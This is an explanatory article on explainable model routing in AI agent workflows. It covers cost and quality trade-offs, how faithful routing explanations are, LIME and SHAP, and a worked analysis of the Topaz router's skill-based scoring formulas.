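# Explainable model routing in agentic workflows

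## How agents divide work among models, and why the choice should be inspectable

Model routing means choosing which of several AI language models should handle a piece of work, usually to save money without losing quality. Explainable model routing also gives the reason for each choice. Both matter to people who build AI agents, which are programs in which a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) works toward a goal over many steps and uses tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment system.

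An agentic workflow is a job that such a program does in several steps, with later steps relying on earlier results. A subtask is one step that can go to a model on its own. *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (Okamoto, Erol and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support desk with six subtasks. The agent classifies the incoming ticket, searches the company's help documents, diagnoses the technical fault, calculates any refund, drafts a reply and, if a person has to take over, summarises the case. These subtasks differ in difficulty and in how serious a mistake would be. A wrong diagnosis wastes engineers' time, but a clumsy summary is tolerable because a colleague reviews it anyway.

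### Why agents mix models

Companies sell access to language models by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026). Its standard price in OpenAI's *Flagship models* is $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written. OpenAI's small model, GPT-6 Luna, costs one-eightieth as much, at $0.10 and $0.50, and TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that this price was still in force on 1 December. A step that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 costs 12 cents on Astra and 0.15 cents on Luna, so a job of six such steps costs 72 cents on Astra and just under one cent on Luna.

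List prices are only a rough guide to the bill, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues ran eight models on thousands of requests that called for a tool. GPT-5-mini cost slightly more per request than Kimi-K2.5, although its list price was less than half of Kimi-K2.5's for input and two thirds for output.

How much the models differ in ability depends heavily on the work. On those tool requests, GPT-5-nano, the model with the lowest cost per request, answered 79.2% correctly against 82.3% for the best model, at less than a twentieth of the cost. The gap can be much wider on long jobs. In *Partial Routing*, Arya and Jain (2026) gave models 23 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test that allows runs of up to eight hours. GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-priced model, passed 54.3% of them and Luna passed 8.7%. But long jobs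 also contain routine stretches, and builders of agents hope to avoid paying frontier prices for those. OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives the example of a legal start-up that uses a small model to extract text from handwritten memos and a large one for analysis.

### Who picks the model, and when

The oldest arrangement is a fixed table, written into the program by a developer, that assigns a model to each kind of step. OpenAI's *Building agents* recommends this arrangement for conversational products, with GPT-5.6 Terra to chat with the user and GPT-6 Astra for more demanding tasks. The program needs to know only the kind of step to choose a model.

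A router replaces the table with a calculation. A router is any component, program or model that decides which language model handles a request or subtask, and the model pool is the set of models it may choose from. Many routers choose once, at the start, and give the whole job to one model. Switchcraft does this for a single tool request. A small classifier estimates the probability that each of the eight models in the pool will answer correctly. The router discards every model below 50% and picks the cheapest of the rest, or the model with the highest probability if none is left. A cascade tries a cheap model first and escalates to a stronger one if the first answer seems unreliable. FrugalGPT, presented by Chen and colleagues in 2023, cut costs this way. RouteLLM, presented by Ong and colleagues in 2024, was instead trained on human preferences between answers to choose a weak or a strong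 model directly.

Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouter*, a software library for building and comparing routers, put all these designs under one formula. The router should choose so as to maximise

expected quality − λ × cost,

where λ is a number, zero or higher, that fixes how much quality the operator will give up to save a unit of cost. At λ = 0 money is no object.

A router can also assign a model to each subtask before the job begins. Topaz, a router that scores models on named skills, does this from a developer's list of subtasks. It can send the refund calculation and the escalation summary to different models, which a whole-job router cannot do. But the assignments stay fixed once the job is running, so a diagnosis that turns out harder than its description suggested stays with the model originally assigned to it.

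In the last arrangement, a lead model runs the job and hands pieces to a worker, usually a cheaper model, as they come up. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can start workers this way, and Arya and Jain point out that without further guidance, the lead uses its own judgment to decide what to delegate. The lead also decides how to divide the job, often in the same few lines of output. There may be no table of scores that anyone can check afterwards to see why it made a choice.

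### The case for inspection

Suppose the support desk sends a customer the wrong refund. The work may have been divided badly, with no step for checking the customer's contract, so no model could have calculated the right amount. The router may have given the calculation to a model that is poor at arithmetic. Or the router may have chosen sensibly and a good model made a mistake. The customer's email looks the same in all three cases, but an engineer would add a step in the first, change the router in the second and perhaps rewrite the instructions in the third.

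Errors also accumulate over a workflow, which makes their source hard to find. If each of six steps succeeds 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, all six succeed in 0.95⁶ of jobs, or about 74%. If a router then moves one step to a cheaper model that succeeds 80% of the time, the job's success rate falls to 0.95⁵ × 0.80, or about 62%. The operator sees more failures, but even an engineer who suspected the right step would find that it had succeeded in nearly half of the failed jobs, because the other five steps still fail at their old rate.

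In practice, the steps of a workflow are seldom independent. A later step can repair an earlier mistake or build on it. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the second case with an agent that must look up a share price and then place an order. If the model skips the lookup and invents a price, the order that follows is well formed but wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues ran every model in the pool on each of 12,267 requests, so they could measure how often their router, Switchcraft, was to blame for a failure. In 7.4% of requests, Switchcraft picked a model that failed when another would have succeeded. In a further 9.7%, every model failed, so no choice of model would have helped. Someone who read only the wrong answers could not tell the two groups apart, and would be wrong more often than not if they blamed the router. An operator who runs only the chosen model cannot make this comparison. The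 figures also cover only single requests, so they leave out errors in dividing up a job.

In the same measurements, Switchcraft chose a model that answered correctly when a cheaper one would have done so too in 42.0% of cases, or about half of its correct answers. Because the customer is satisfied and the log shows a success, looking only at wrong answers would not reveal that the operator paid more than necessary.

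Explaining why a router chose a model takes the estimates, prices and settings behind the choice, as well as the model's name. Take the 12-cent and 0.15-cent steps from earlier, let quality be the chance of success, and suppose that a router estimates that chance at 95% for Astra and 80% for Luna. With cost in dollars and λ at 1, the formula gives Astra 0.83 and Luna 0.80, so the router picks Astra. If the operator raises λ to 2, the scores become 0.71 and 0.80, and the router picks Luna. But it would also pick Luna at λ = 1 if it overestimated Luna's chance of success at 90%. In the first case, Luna wins because of a preference that the operator set and can change. In the second, it wins because of a bad estimate, and changing the preference would hide the error without correcting it.

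Okamoto and colleagues have this distinction in mind when they say developers cannot currently tell sensible economy from failures caused by a tight budget. They argue that without grounded explanations, developers must trust the router blindly, check every decision by hand, or give up on routing and pay for the most expensive models, and that none of these options scales. They do not measure any of this, but Agarwal and colleagues provide some evidence for the third outcome. They interviewed a dozen enterprise teams and found that teams defaulted to large, widely used models and overspent as a result.

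### Objections

Using one strong model throughout can be a reasonable choice. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* recommends building a prototype with the most capable model for every task, measuring how well the agent does, then trying smaller models to see where results remain acceptable. Using one model also makes bad results easier to investigate, because a router can't have caused them. It can produce better results, too. In a single run on ten web-application projects, Arya and Jain found that GPT-6.1 Sol alone scored 5.2 points out of 100 higher than Sol working with Luna, though the pair cost only 37% as much as Sol alone. Their main trial on the same projects, with other models, found the opposite at its highest delegation setting. For a company with a few hundred valuable jobs a month, the savings may not justify the work of running a router.

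The case for using the strongest model at every step weakens as volume grows. At the prices above, a million six-step jobs cost $720,000 on Astra and $9,000 on Luna, so it matters which steps need the more expensive model. The strongest model is also not always easy to identify. In the Switchcraft tests, GPT-5.4 cost about 50% more per request than GPT-5.3-chat and was slightly less accurate. Feng and colleagues report that learned routers did 14.6% better, in relative terms, than the best single model on their benchmark, though splitting a request over several rounds and models did not reliably improve on choosing one model once. Switchcraft's lead in accuracy over the best single model was within the variation between training runs, but its cost was clearly lower, by 84%. The case for routing is therefore strong on cost, while the evidence that it improves quality is mixed.

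A team that requests a single model may still get answers from others. Safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 send many flagged queries about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. This fallback is automatic in most Claude applications, but customers who use Anthropic's API must configure it themselves.

Assignments written by hand are easy to inspect. Anyone can read a table with six rows, and its author can note beside each row why that model is there. For a stable workflow with a handful of subtasks and two or three models, a router's explanation would seem to add little. But the table can go out of date when the models change. OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the date on which GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 stop accepting requests, and TecAdmin warns that those requests won't be rerouted automatically. The recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input,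 so the original reason for a row's assignment may no longer hold even after someone updates the model name.

A table also treats all requests in the same row alike, however easy or hard. Simple written rules do not obviously solve this. Agarwal and colleagues tested rules for choosing a model based on request length, the number of available tools and the number of conversation turns, with thresholds fitted to training data. The best rule reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the trained router, and cost six times as much. A table also cannot list subtasks that emerge only while the agent is working.

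Operators can reasonably judge a router by its results alone when results are plentiful and quick to score, and mistakes do little harm. A team can run two router settings side by side for a week and keep the better one without knowing why it did better. But this can take many results. To detect the fall from 74% to 62% in the example above, a conventional statistical comparison (5% significance, 80% power) needs about 250 jobs before the change and 250 after it. If the team knows which step moved to a different model and scores that step directly, about 75 before and 75 after are enough. A busy support desk collects either number in a day, but a team whose agent builds one large application a week would need more than a year to collect even 75.

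Some mistakes also do damage before statistics can reveal them. The share order with an invented price costs money the first time it happens, and so does an order to sell when the user asked to buy. If engineers can see beforehand which steps will go to the cheaper model, they can reassign the few where an error is intolerable. Arya and Jain suggest that a software team might keep login and session handling on the stronger model, whatever the saving.

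## What a faithful explanation of a routing choice would have to show

An engineer who moves a step to a stronger model because of an explanation is assuming that the stated reason actually determined the routing choice. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the system reached its result. Both terms are older than their paper, but they found that many researchers confused the two or did not say which one they were measuring.

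An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a program that learns to write explanations from examples that people wrote. It learns what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing ties its sentences to the calculation they describe. Such a program, attached to a router, might attribute a choice to a model's "strong reasoning" when the choice was based on price. A lead model that writes out its own reasons for delegating raises the same doubt. Jacovi and Goldberg think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The harm is smaller at a support desk, where such an explanation might lead an engineer to change the wrong setting.

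### Three questions about one choice

The question of whether a routing explanation is true can mean any of three things. A hypothetical router at the support desk, for example, scores three models for the refund calculation. For each model, it multiplies the arithmetic score by 0.6 and the writing score by 0.4, adds the results and subtracts a penalty for price.

| Model | Arithmetic | Writing | Price penalty | Total |
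|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.66 |

The router picks B, and the logged reason is that B was much cheaper than A, the runner-up, and only somewhat weaker at arithmetic. This explanation is faithful because B's lead of 0.11 over A comes from losing 0.09 on arithmetic and gaining 0.20 on price. "B writes more clearly" would be unfaithful because all three models have the same writing score.

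A faithful explanation can still mislead if the scores do not measure the skills they are named after. Suppose the arithmetic scores came from a school mathematics competition. B scored 0.80, but it may be much worse at working out a refund, which requires reading a contract, finding the right dates and charging for part of a month. Checking the router's calculations would not reveal this problem, because it lies in the validity of the inputs.

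The calculation also doesn't show which model ran. If B's provider had an outage, the software might have passed the request to C. The explanation would still be faithful and the scores might be valid, but B would have had no part in the refund. To identify the model that ran, a reader needs the execution record, which the software writes when a model answers. With the fallback on Claude Fable 5.2, the model that responds can likewise differ from the one the customer requested.

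Even when the scores are sound and B ran as planned, the log may wrongly list B's writing as the reason it was chosen. Nobody notices the error because the refunds are correct. But if an engineer later raises the weight on writing to make the router favour A, nothing will change.

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what philosophy and psychology can offer AI research, distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it, which means showing that the decision was good. The fact that B got 98% of last month's refunds right would justify using B, but it would not explain this router's choice, because the router never used that figure.

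### Why this model rather than another

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. An explanation that compares what happened with a particular alternative is called contrastive. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opened a door because she was hot. This explains why she did not leave the door closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot was a reason to do either.

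*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) uses hiring as an example, and choosing a model is similar. A firm might explain why it hired someone by pointing to her degree, but if the other finalist had the same degree, it does not explain why the firm preferred her. Writing is like the degree in the table above, since it adds 0.36 to B's total but has no bearing on the choice. The explanation for choosing B depends on which model it is compared with. B beat A because it was cheaper, despite its weaker arithmetic, and beat C because it was better at arithmetic, despite its higher price.

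Saying that a model met the requirements doesn't explain why the router chose it if every candidate met them. In one published explanation from Topaz, the router chose Gemini 3 Pro for ticket classification and the escalation summary because it "fully satisfied the required skill sets". On its own, that is a reason to prefer Gemini only if the other models fell short. Okamoto and colleagues report that most pairings of a model with a subtask reached the maximum capability score before they rescaled Topaz's scores, so the same words would have fitted most choices.

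Jacovi and colleagues measured how much a factor's role in a model's choice can depend on which alternative the choice is compared with. They took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Such models tend to answer "follows" when the second sentence reuses the words of the first. When the researchers removed information about shared words from the model's internal representation, its preference for "follows" over "neither" dropped by 0.433 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its preference for "follows" over "contradicts" dropped by only 0.006.

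For a router, the runner-up is a sensible default comparison, because it would have run if the scores had been slightly different. Operators will sometimes want a different comparison. They may ask why this ticket went to B when a similar one went to A, or why the refund step went to A last month and goes to B now. The second question can be answered only if someone kept last month's scores and settings. Miller also cites philosophers who hold that some why-questions involve no alternative and are requests for the whole chain of causes. An auditor reconstructing an incident might ask one of these, so the log should keep the full calculation, even if the operator's screen explains only the difference between two models.

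### Readable routers and after-the-fact explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. She thinks the same applies to troubleshooting, which is closer to a router operator's concern. The usual after-the-fact explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, but one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell when.

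An explanation can closely match a model's predictions and still rely on different inputs. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could closely match the model's predictions even though the model never uses race. The same mistake is possible when explaining a router. If the models in a pool that are good at arithmetic are also the expensive ones, "it sends hard arithmetic to models that are good at arithmetic" and "it sends hard arithmetic to expensive models" predict the same choices until prices change.

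Rudin prefers models like the invented router above, because anyone can redo the sum. For structured data with meaningful features, Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, draws on more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted reoffending about as well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

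Routers start from messier data, because a request arrives as text and someone has to turn it into features before a readable rule can use it. The simple rules that Agarwal and colleagues tested were readable but did worse than the trained router. Better features may close much of that gap. *LLMRank* (2025) describes a router built on readable features of the prompt and reports that it achieves 89.2% of the utility of an ideal router. Rudin accepts that readable models take more effort and expertise to build, but thinks the effort is worthwhile when the stakes are high. Her more modest proposal, that anyone introducing an unreadable model should report how accurate the readable alternatives are, would suit routers well.

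Jacovi and Goldberg reply that someone still has to verify the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable". Researchers once treated attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights some words more heavily than others, as a direct view of what the model relied on, but later experiments cast doubt on this. With a table of scores, a reader can follow every step of the sum and still misunderstand a column heading. Okamoto and colleagues acknowledge that explanations like theirs are only as meaningful as the list of skills they are based on. If a language model turns the table into prose, that prose is a further explanation added afterwards, and it may not be faithful to the table.

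### What LIME and SHAP would return for a router

Many routers are neural classifiers that people can't interpret directly. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single output of such a system by deleting parts of the input. For a ticket that reads "Please refund the unused months of my annual plan", LIME makes many copies with different words missing, runs the router on each, and records the probability the router assigns to model A. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to copies closer to the original, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. A large positive weight on "annual" would mean that the word raised the probability of A. LIME explains each possible output separately, so a router with eight models would have eight lists of weighted words.

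Such lists can expose a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, with 94% accuracy on unseen messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The same method might expose a router that sent tickets to an expensive model because of a phrase in one customer's email signature. But the weighted sum is only an approximation, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful sum if the system is highly non-linear even close to the input being explained.

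SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the average output and divides the difference between that and the actual output among the inputs. It brings in the inputs one at a time and notes how much each changes the expected result. The amount can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. When the output is a weighted sum of independent inputs, each input's share is simply

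weight × (value − average value).

In the invented pool, the average arithmetic score is 0.75 and the average price penalty is 0.10. For model B, SHAP would attribute 0.6 × (0.80 − 0.75) = +0.03 to arithmetic, −(0.05 − 0.10) = +0.05 to price, and zero to writing. Adding these contributions to the pool's average total of 0.71 gives B's total of 0.79.

The result is correct, but it could mislead an operator who wants to know why B beat A. It compares B with the pool average, so arithmetic counts in B's favour even though A was better at it. With A's values instead of the averages, the same formula gives −0.09 for arithmetic and +0.20 for price, which answers the operator's question.

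SHAP and LIME can also disagree. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares them on a system that predicts credit risk. The two methods had eight features in common in their top ten but ranked them differently, and LIME's top feature was eleventh in SHAP's ranking.

Both methods can require running the router many times. This takes little compute with a small classifier, but *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that it is expensive when every run calls a large language model. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies in one of their timings. If GPT-6.2 Astra were the router and read 10,000 tokens before each choice, using that many runs to explain the routing of a 12-cent step would cost $400 at list price.

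Okamoto and colleagues object that such methods describe a router's internal quantities, such as confidence thresholds, and explain little about whether a model suits a task. They have not tested this objection, and whether it holds depends on the router's inputs. For a router that uses skill scores, as in the example, SHAP explains the choice in terms of skills.

### How to test for faithfulness

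People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who understood the system well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out testing faithfulness by whether the explanation helps users make better decisions. A system could highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided.

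A removal test takes out the factor that the explanation names and checks whether the choice changes. Without the price penalty, model A would win with 0.93, so price mattered. Without writing, every total falls by 0.36 and B still wins. A sufficiency test keeps only the named factor. On price alone, C wins because it is the cheapest. So "because of price" passes the removal test but fails the sufficiency test, while "because of price and arithmetic" passes both. However, removal can create inputs unlike any in the router's training data, such as a ticket with half its words missing, and the router may be reacting to the unusual input rather than to the loss of the factor.

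An intervention changes one factor's value and holds the rest fixed. If B's price penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.17, its total would fall to 0.67 and the router would choose A. At a penalty of 0.10, the router would still choose B, so a single change that has no effect does not show that a factor is irrelevant. Interventions are the best way to separate factors that usually go together, like price and skill in a pool where the strong models are expensive.

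In a prediction test, someone who has the explanation and the request, but no access to the router, tries to predict which model the router will choose. If the explanation is a rule, a computer can apply it to thousands of requests and count how often the rule's choice matches the router's. This suits global explanations, such as "refunds go to B unless the contract runs for more than a year". But a rule can predict the router's choices well while relying on different factors, as in Rudin's example, so good predictions are weak evidence of faithfulness.

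Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any approximate explanation will pass every test on every input. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which tasks or kinds of input. LIME might be reliable for a router's refund decisions but unreliable for its technical diagnoses. When the whole calculation is on record, as it is for the invented router, operators can rerun it exactly, so they can reasonably demand more than an approximation.

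### When the tests disagree

Two sound tests of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this with an invented scoring function that has four inputs and gives a score of 20. It compares three explanations, each of which is best under a different test. The first predicts exactly how far the score falls when each input is removed. The second picks the two inputs that best preserve the score on their own. Keeping only those two lowers the score by 13 points, compared with 14 and 19 for the other explanations. The third picks the two inputs whose removal lowers the score most, by 19 points compared with 15 and 14.

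Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete. A faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but a list of important inputs leaves the claim ambiguous. "Price and arithmetic" could mean that the choice depended on them, or that they were enough to produce it. They rewrite eight published tests in a common form and show that the tests differ in which altered inputs they try, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. On this view, testers have to justify those choices by how people will use the explanation.

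US lenders that refuse credit must send the applicant a notice stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a relative of SHAP that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and names the factors that contribute most to the difference. Their example used a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval line, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short. In routing, the nearest equivalent to that profile is the runner-up, the model the router ranked second.

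Factors that act together are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The bank's method assigns 2 points each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries instead. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

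Testing factors one at a time can also miss factors that mattered. Suppose a router sends refunds to model A if the amount exceeds $500 or the customer has a business contract, and a request meets both conditions. Removing either condition doesn't change the choice, so the test finds no effect from either, even though each was enough to select A. An engineer deciding which setting to change needs to know what the choice depended on, which requires changing factors both individually and in pairs, and comparing the chosen model with the runner-up. Someone checking whether the stated reasons were enough to produce the choice needs the sufficiency test. For forecasting next month's bill, a rule that predicts the router's choices well is enough, even if it doesn't reflect how the router makes them.

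If the purpose decides the test, a vendor can also pick a test that its explanations pass. Shanklin and colleagues ask evaluators to publish their choices and the reasons for them, but fixing those choices before running the test would be a stronger safeguard. Their analysis covers only explanations that score or select inputs, so anyone applying it to a routing explanation in prose must first work out which factors the explanation names, which alternative it compares against, and whether it presents the factors as necessary or only sufficient. This is easy for the log entry about model B, but "Selected for its overall suitability" names no factor and no alternative, so none of these tests could show it to be false.

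## Topaz, a router that scores models on named skills

Topaz assigns subtasks to models using calculations that a developer can redo by hand. Okamoto and colleagues presented it in April 2026 at a workshop on explainable AI in Barcelona, and demonstrated it on the customer-support desk with six subtasks and a pool of five models. The demonstration shows that a router can record every number behind a choice and turn the record into a readable account, but the paper contains no experiments that test whether Topaz chooses well.

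### BELLA, the forerunner

Two of Topaz's three designers had already worked on a skill-based router called BELLA. *Trust by Design* (Okamoto, Erol and Matlin, 2026) describes how BELLA would learn what models are good at by having another language model, the critic, review their work. The critic reads a benchmark question, the reference answer and a model's output, then lists the skills the model showed, the skills it lacked, and how much each one mattered. The critic can describe the same skill in different words, such as "accurate arithmetic" and "mathematical computation", so a clustering step merges similar phrases into one skill. A model's score on a skill is the share of questions needing that skill on which the model showed it.

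For a new task, the user or a language model lists the required skills. BELLA discards every model that scores below a minimum on any of these skills, then picks the model with the best expected performance among those that fit the budget.

BELLA has no published results. Okamoto and colleagues call it a "framework design requiring empirical validation" and propose testing it on financial benchmarks against RouteLLM, FrugalGPT and an ideal router. Okamoto's website credits BELLA with "competitive task performance" at lower cost, but the paper contains no measurement of either.

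Topaz also uses skill profiles, with a fixed list of eight skills: logical reasoning, mathematical reasoning, tool use, code generation, writing quality, summarisation, factual knowledge and instruction following. It scores models on these skills from public benchmark results, so nobody has to run the candidates or have a critic read their output. However, a profile can only be as good as the match between the benchmarks and the work being routed.

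### From benchmark scores to a skill profile

Topaz first uses a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to assess what each benchmark measures. The model reads a description of the benchmark, sometimes with a few sample questions, and divides a total weight of 1 among the eight skills. Its instructions are to set irrelevant skills to zero and give a one-sentence reason for every other weight. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs for models to fix, it assigned 0.40 to logical reasoning, 0.30 to code generation and 0.30 to tool use.

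The reasons make the weights easier to review, but they may not be why the model chose those weights. The prescribed format puts each weight before its reason, so the model has already chosen the weight when it writes the reason.

Topaz then divides each model's benchmark score by the highest score that any model has achieved on that benchmark. The capability of model m on skill s is a weighted average of the results:

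C(m, s) = Σ w(b, s) × n(m, b) ÷ Σ w(b, s)

Both sums run over the benchmarks b. Here w(b, s) is the weight of skill s in benchmark b, and n(m, b) is model m's score on that benchmark as a fraction of the best score. Three of the ten benchmarks count toward tool use. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, has a weight of 0.70, and SWE-bench Verified and SearchArena have weights of 0.30 each. The leaderboard therefore accounts for 0.70 ÷ 1.30, or 54%, of the weight in a model's tool-use score.

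A developer can see from these weights what each skill score measures, which is sometimes not what the skill's name suggests. The summarisation score comes entirely from SearchArena, where people vote for the better of two answers that draw on web searches. A model that writes popular search answers therefore counts as a good summariser, even if it can't condense a long support ticket. For mathematical reasoning, 61% of the weight comes from two sets of competition problems, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, which have little in common with a refund calculation.

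Dividing by the top score also treats different kinds of benchmark alike. SearchArena uses Elo ratings, in which only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Its highest rating was 1,224. A model rated 100 points lower would lose about 64% of votes against the leader, yet its normalised score would be 0.92. On a test marked from 0 to 100, the same score would mean that the model got 92% as many questions right as the leader.

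### What a subtask needs

The developer supplies a name and description for every subtask, and Gemini 3.0 Flash divides a weight of 1 among the skills that each subtask requires. It then assesses all the subtasks together, scores each from 0 to 1 on complexity and quality sensitivity, and estimates how many tokens a model will read and write for it. Complexity is how hard the subtask is compared with the others. Quality sensitivity is how important it is to get the subtask right rather than save money, and Gemini is instructed to give a 1 only when errors would be damaging, hard to detect or likely to spread to later steps.

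The model scores subtasks relative to one another, so each score depends on the other subtasks in the workflow. If a developer adds a very hard seventh step and runs the profiling again, the complexity score for the diagnosis may fall even though the diagnosis has not changed.

Technical diagnosis received the highest scores at the support desk, 0.95 for complexity and 1.00 for quality sensitivity. The escalation summary received 0.30 and 0.40. A language model estimated these values, which look sensible but are not based on the consequences of past mistakes.

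### How Topaz matches a model to a subtask

The match score compares what the subtask needs with what the model offers:

M(t, m) = Σ R(t, s) × min(1, κ × C(m, s) ÷ (k(t) × R(t, s)))

The sum runs over the skills s that subtask t requires. R(t, s) is the weight of the skill in the subtask's requirements, k(t) is the subtask's complexity, and κ (kappa) is a calibration factor of 0.2. Multiplying complexity by the requirement gives the skill level the subtask needs, and the fraction is the share of that level the model reaches. Because the fraction is capped at 1, a model gets no credit for ability beyond what the subtask needs, so strong writing cannot make up for weak tool use.

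Technical diagnosis requires 0.40 logical reasoning, 0.30 tool use, 0.10 instruction following and 0.20 summarisation. Based on the published match scores, Gemini 3 Pro's capability is about 0.99 for logical reasoning and 0.953 for tool use, and high enough to reach the cap for instruction following and summarisation.

| Skill | Requirement | Level needed (× 0.95) | Gemini's level (× 0.2) | Share reached | Added to match |
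|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.40 | 0.380 | 0.198 | 0.52 | 0.208 |
| Tool use | 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.191 | 0.67 | 0.201 |
| Instruction following | 0.10 | 0.095 | above the need | 1 | 0.100 |
| Summarisation | 0.20 | 0.190 | above the need | 1 | 0.200 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | | 0.709 |

Match scores are useful for ranking models on one subtask and have little meaning beyond that. Gemini's 0.709 is very close to the ceiling, because with κ at 0.2, even a model that held the record on every benchmark would score only 0.721 on this subtask. The score does not mean that Gemini has a 71% chance of a correct diagnosis or that it lacks 29% of the necessary skill.

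Okamoto and colleagues introduced the calibration factor because most models otherwise reached the cap on most subtasks. Without it, a capability of 0.38 in logical reasoning would fully meet the diagnosis subtask's requirement for that skill, and Gemini's total would be 1. They argue that the two scales need adjusting because benchmarks test models at their limits, while ordinary subtasks require less. They tried nine values between 0.1 and 1.0 and chose 0.2 by hand because it separated the models well, although several models still tie at 1 on ticket classification and the escalation summary.

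They prefer this to a learned adjustment because it is easier to audit. Anyone can see that κ is 0.2 and try another value. But they chose 0.2 for how well it spread the models apart, without considering the models' actual success on support tickets, so a developer has no way to tell whether it should have been 0.3.

When a model is below the cap on a skill, the requirement cancels out of the formula, and the skill adds κ × C(m, s) ÷ k(t) to the match. On technical diagnosis, an extra 0.01 of capability in tool use raises Gemini's match as much as an extra 0.01 in logical reasoning, even though the requirement for logic is a third higher. The requirement only determines where the cap lies. If a developer raised the logic requirement from 0.40 to 0.50 to favour the best reasoner, that change would have no effect by itself. Any effect would come from the other requirements, which would have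 to shrink to keep the total at 1.

### Weighing the match against the cost

The developer sets a cost sensitivity, c, for the whole workflow, from 0 (ignore cost) to 1 (minimise it). Topaz scores each model on each subtask and picks the highest:

S(t, m) = q(t) × max(1 − c, ε) × M(t, m) − c × max(1 − q(t), ε) × P(t, m)

Here q(t) is the subtask's quality sensitivity, and ε (epsilon) is a floor of 0.01. The penalty P(t, m) is the model's cost on the subtask, scaled so that the cheapest model in the pool gets 0 and the most expensive gets 1.

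For the knowledge-base search at c = 0.5, q is 0.55, so the match has a weight of 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 and the penalty a weight of 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. The results for the three leading candidates follow.

| Model | Match | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.981 | 0.154 | 0.235 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.818 | 0.000 | 0.225 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.049 |

Gemini wins by 0.010. The developer can also use the table to work out how much more cost-conscious the setting would have to be for Mistral to win. The two scores are equal at c ≈ 0.56. These calculations use the published penalties, which do not match the paper's own price list. Recalculating the tables reveals several errors, including this one.

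This is the general routing formula, quality − λ × cost, with a separate λ for every subtask. At c = 0.5, λ is 1.5 for the escalation summary, 0.82 for the knowledge-base search and 0.11 for drafting the reply. One setting for the workflow thus produces six exchange rates between quality and money, which depend as much on the language model's estimates of quality sensitivity as on the developer's choice.

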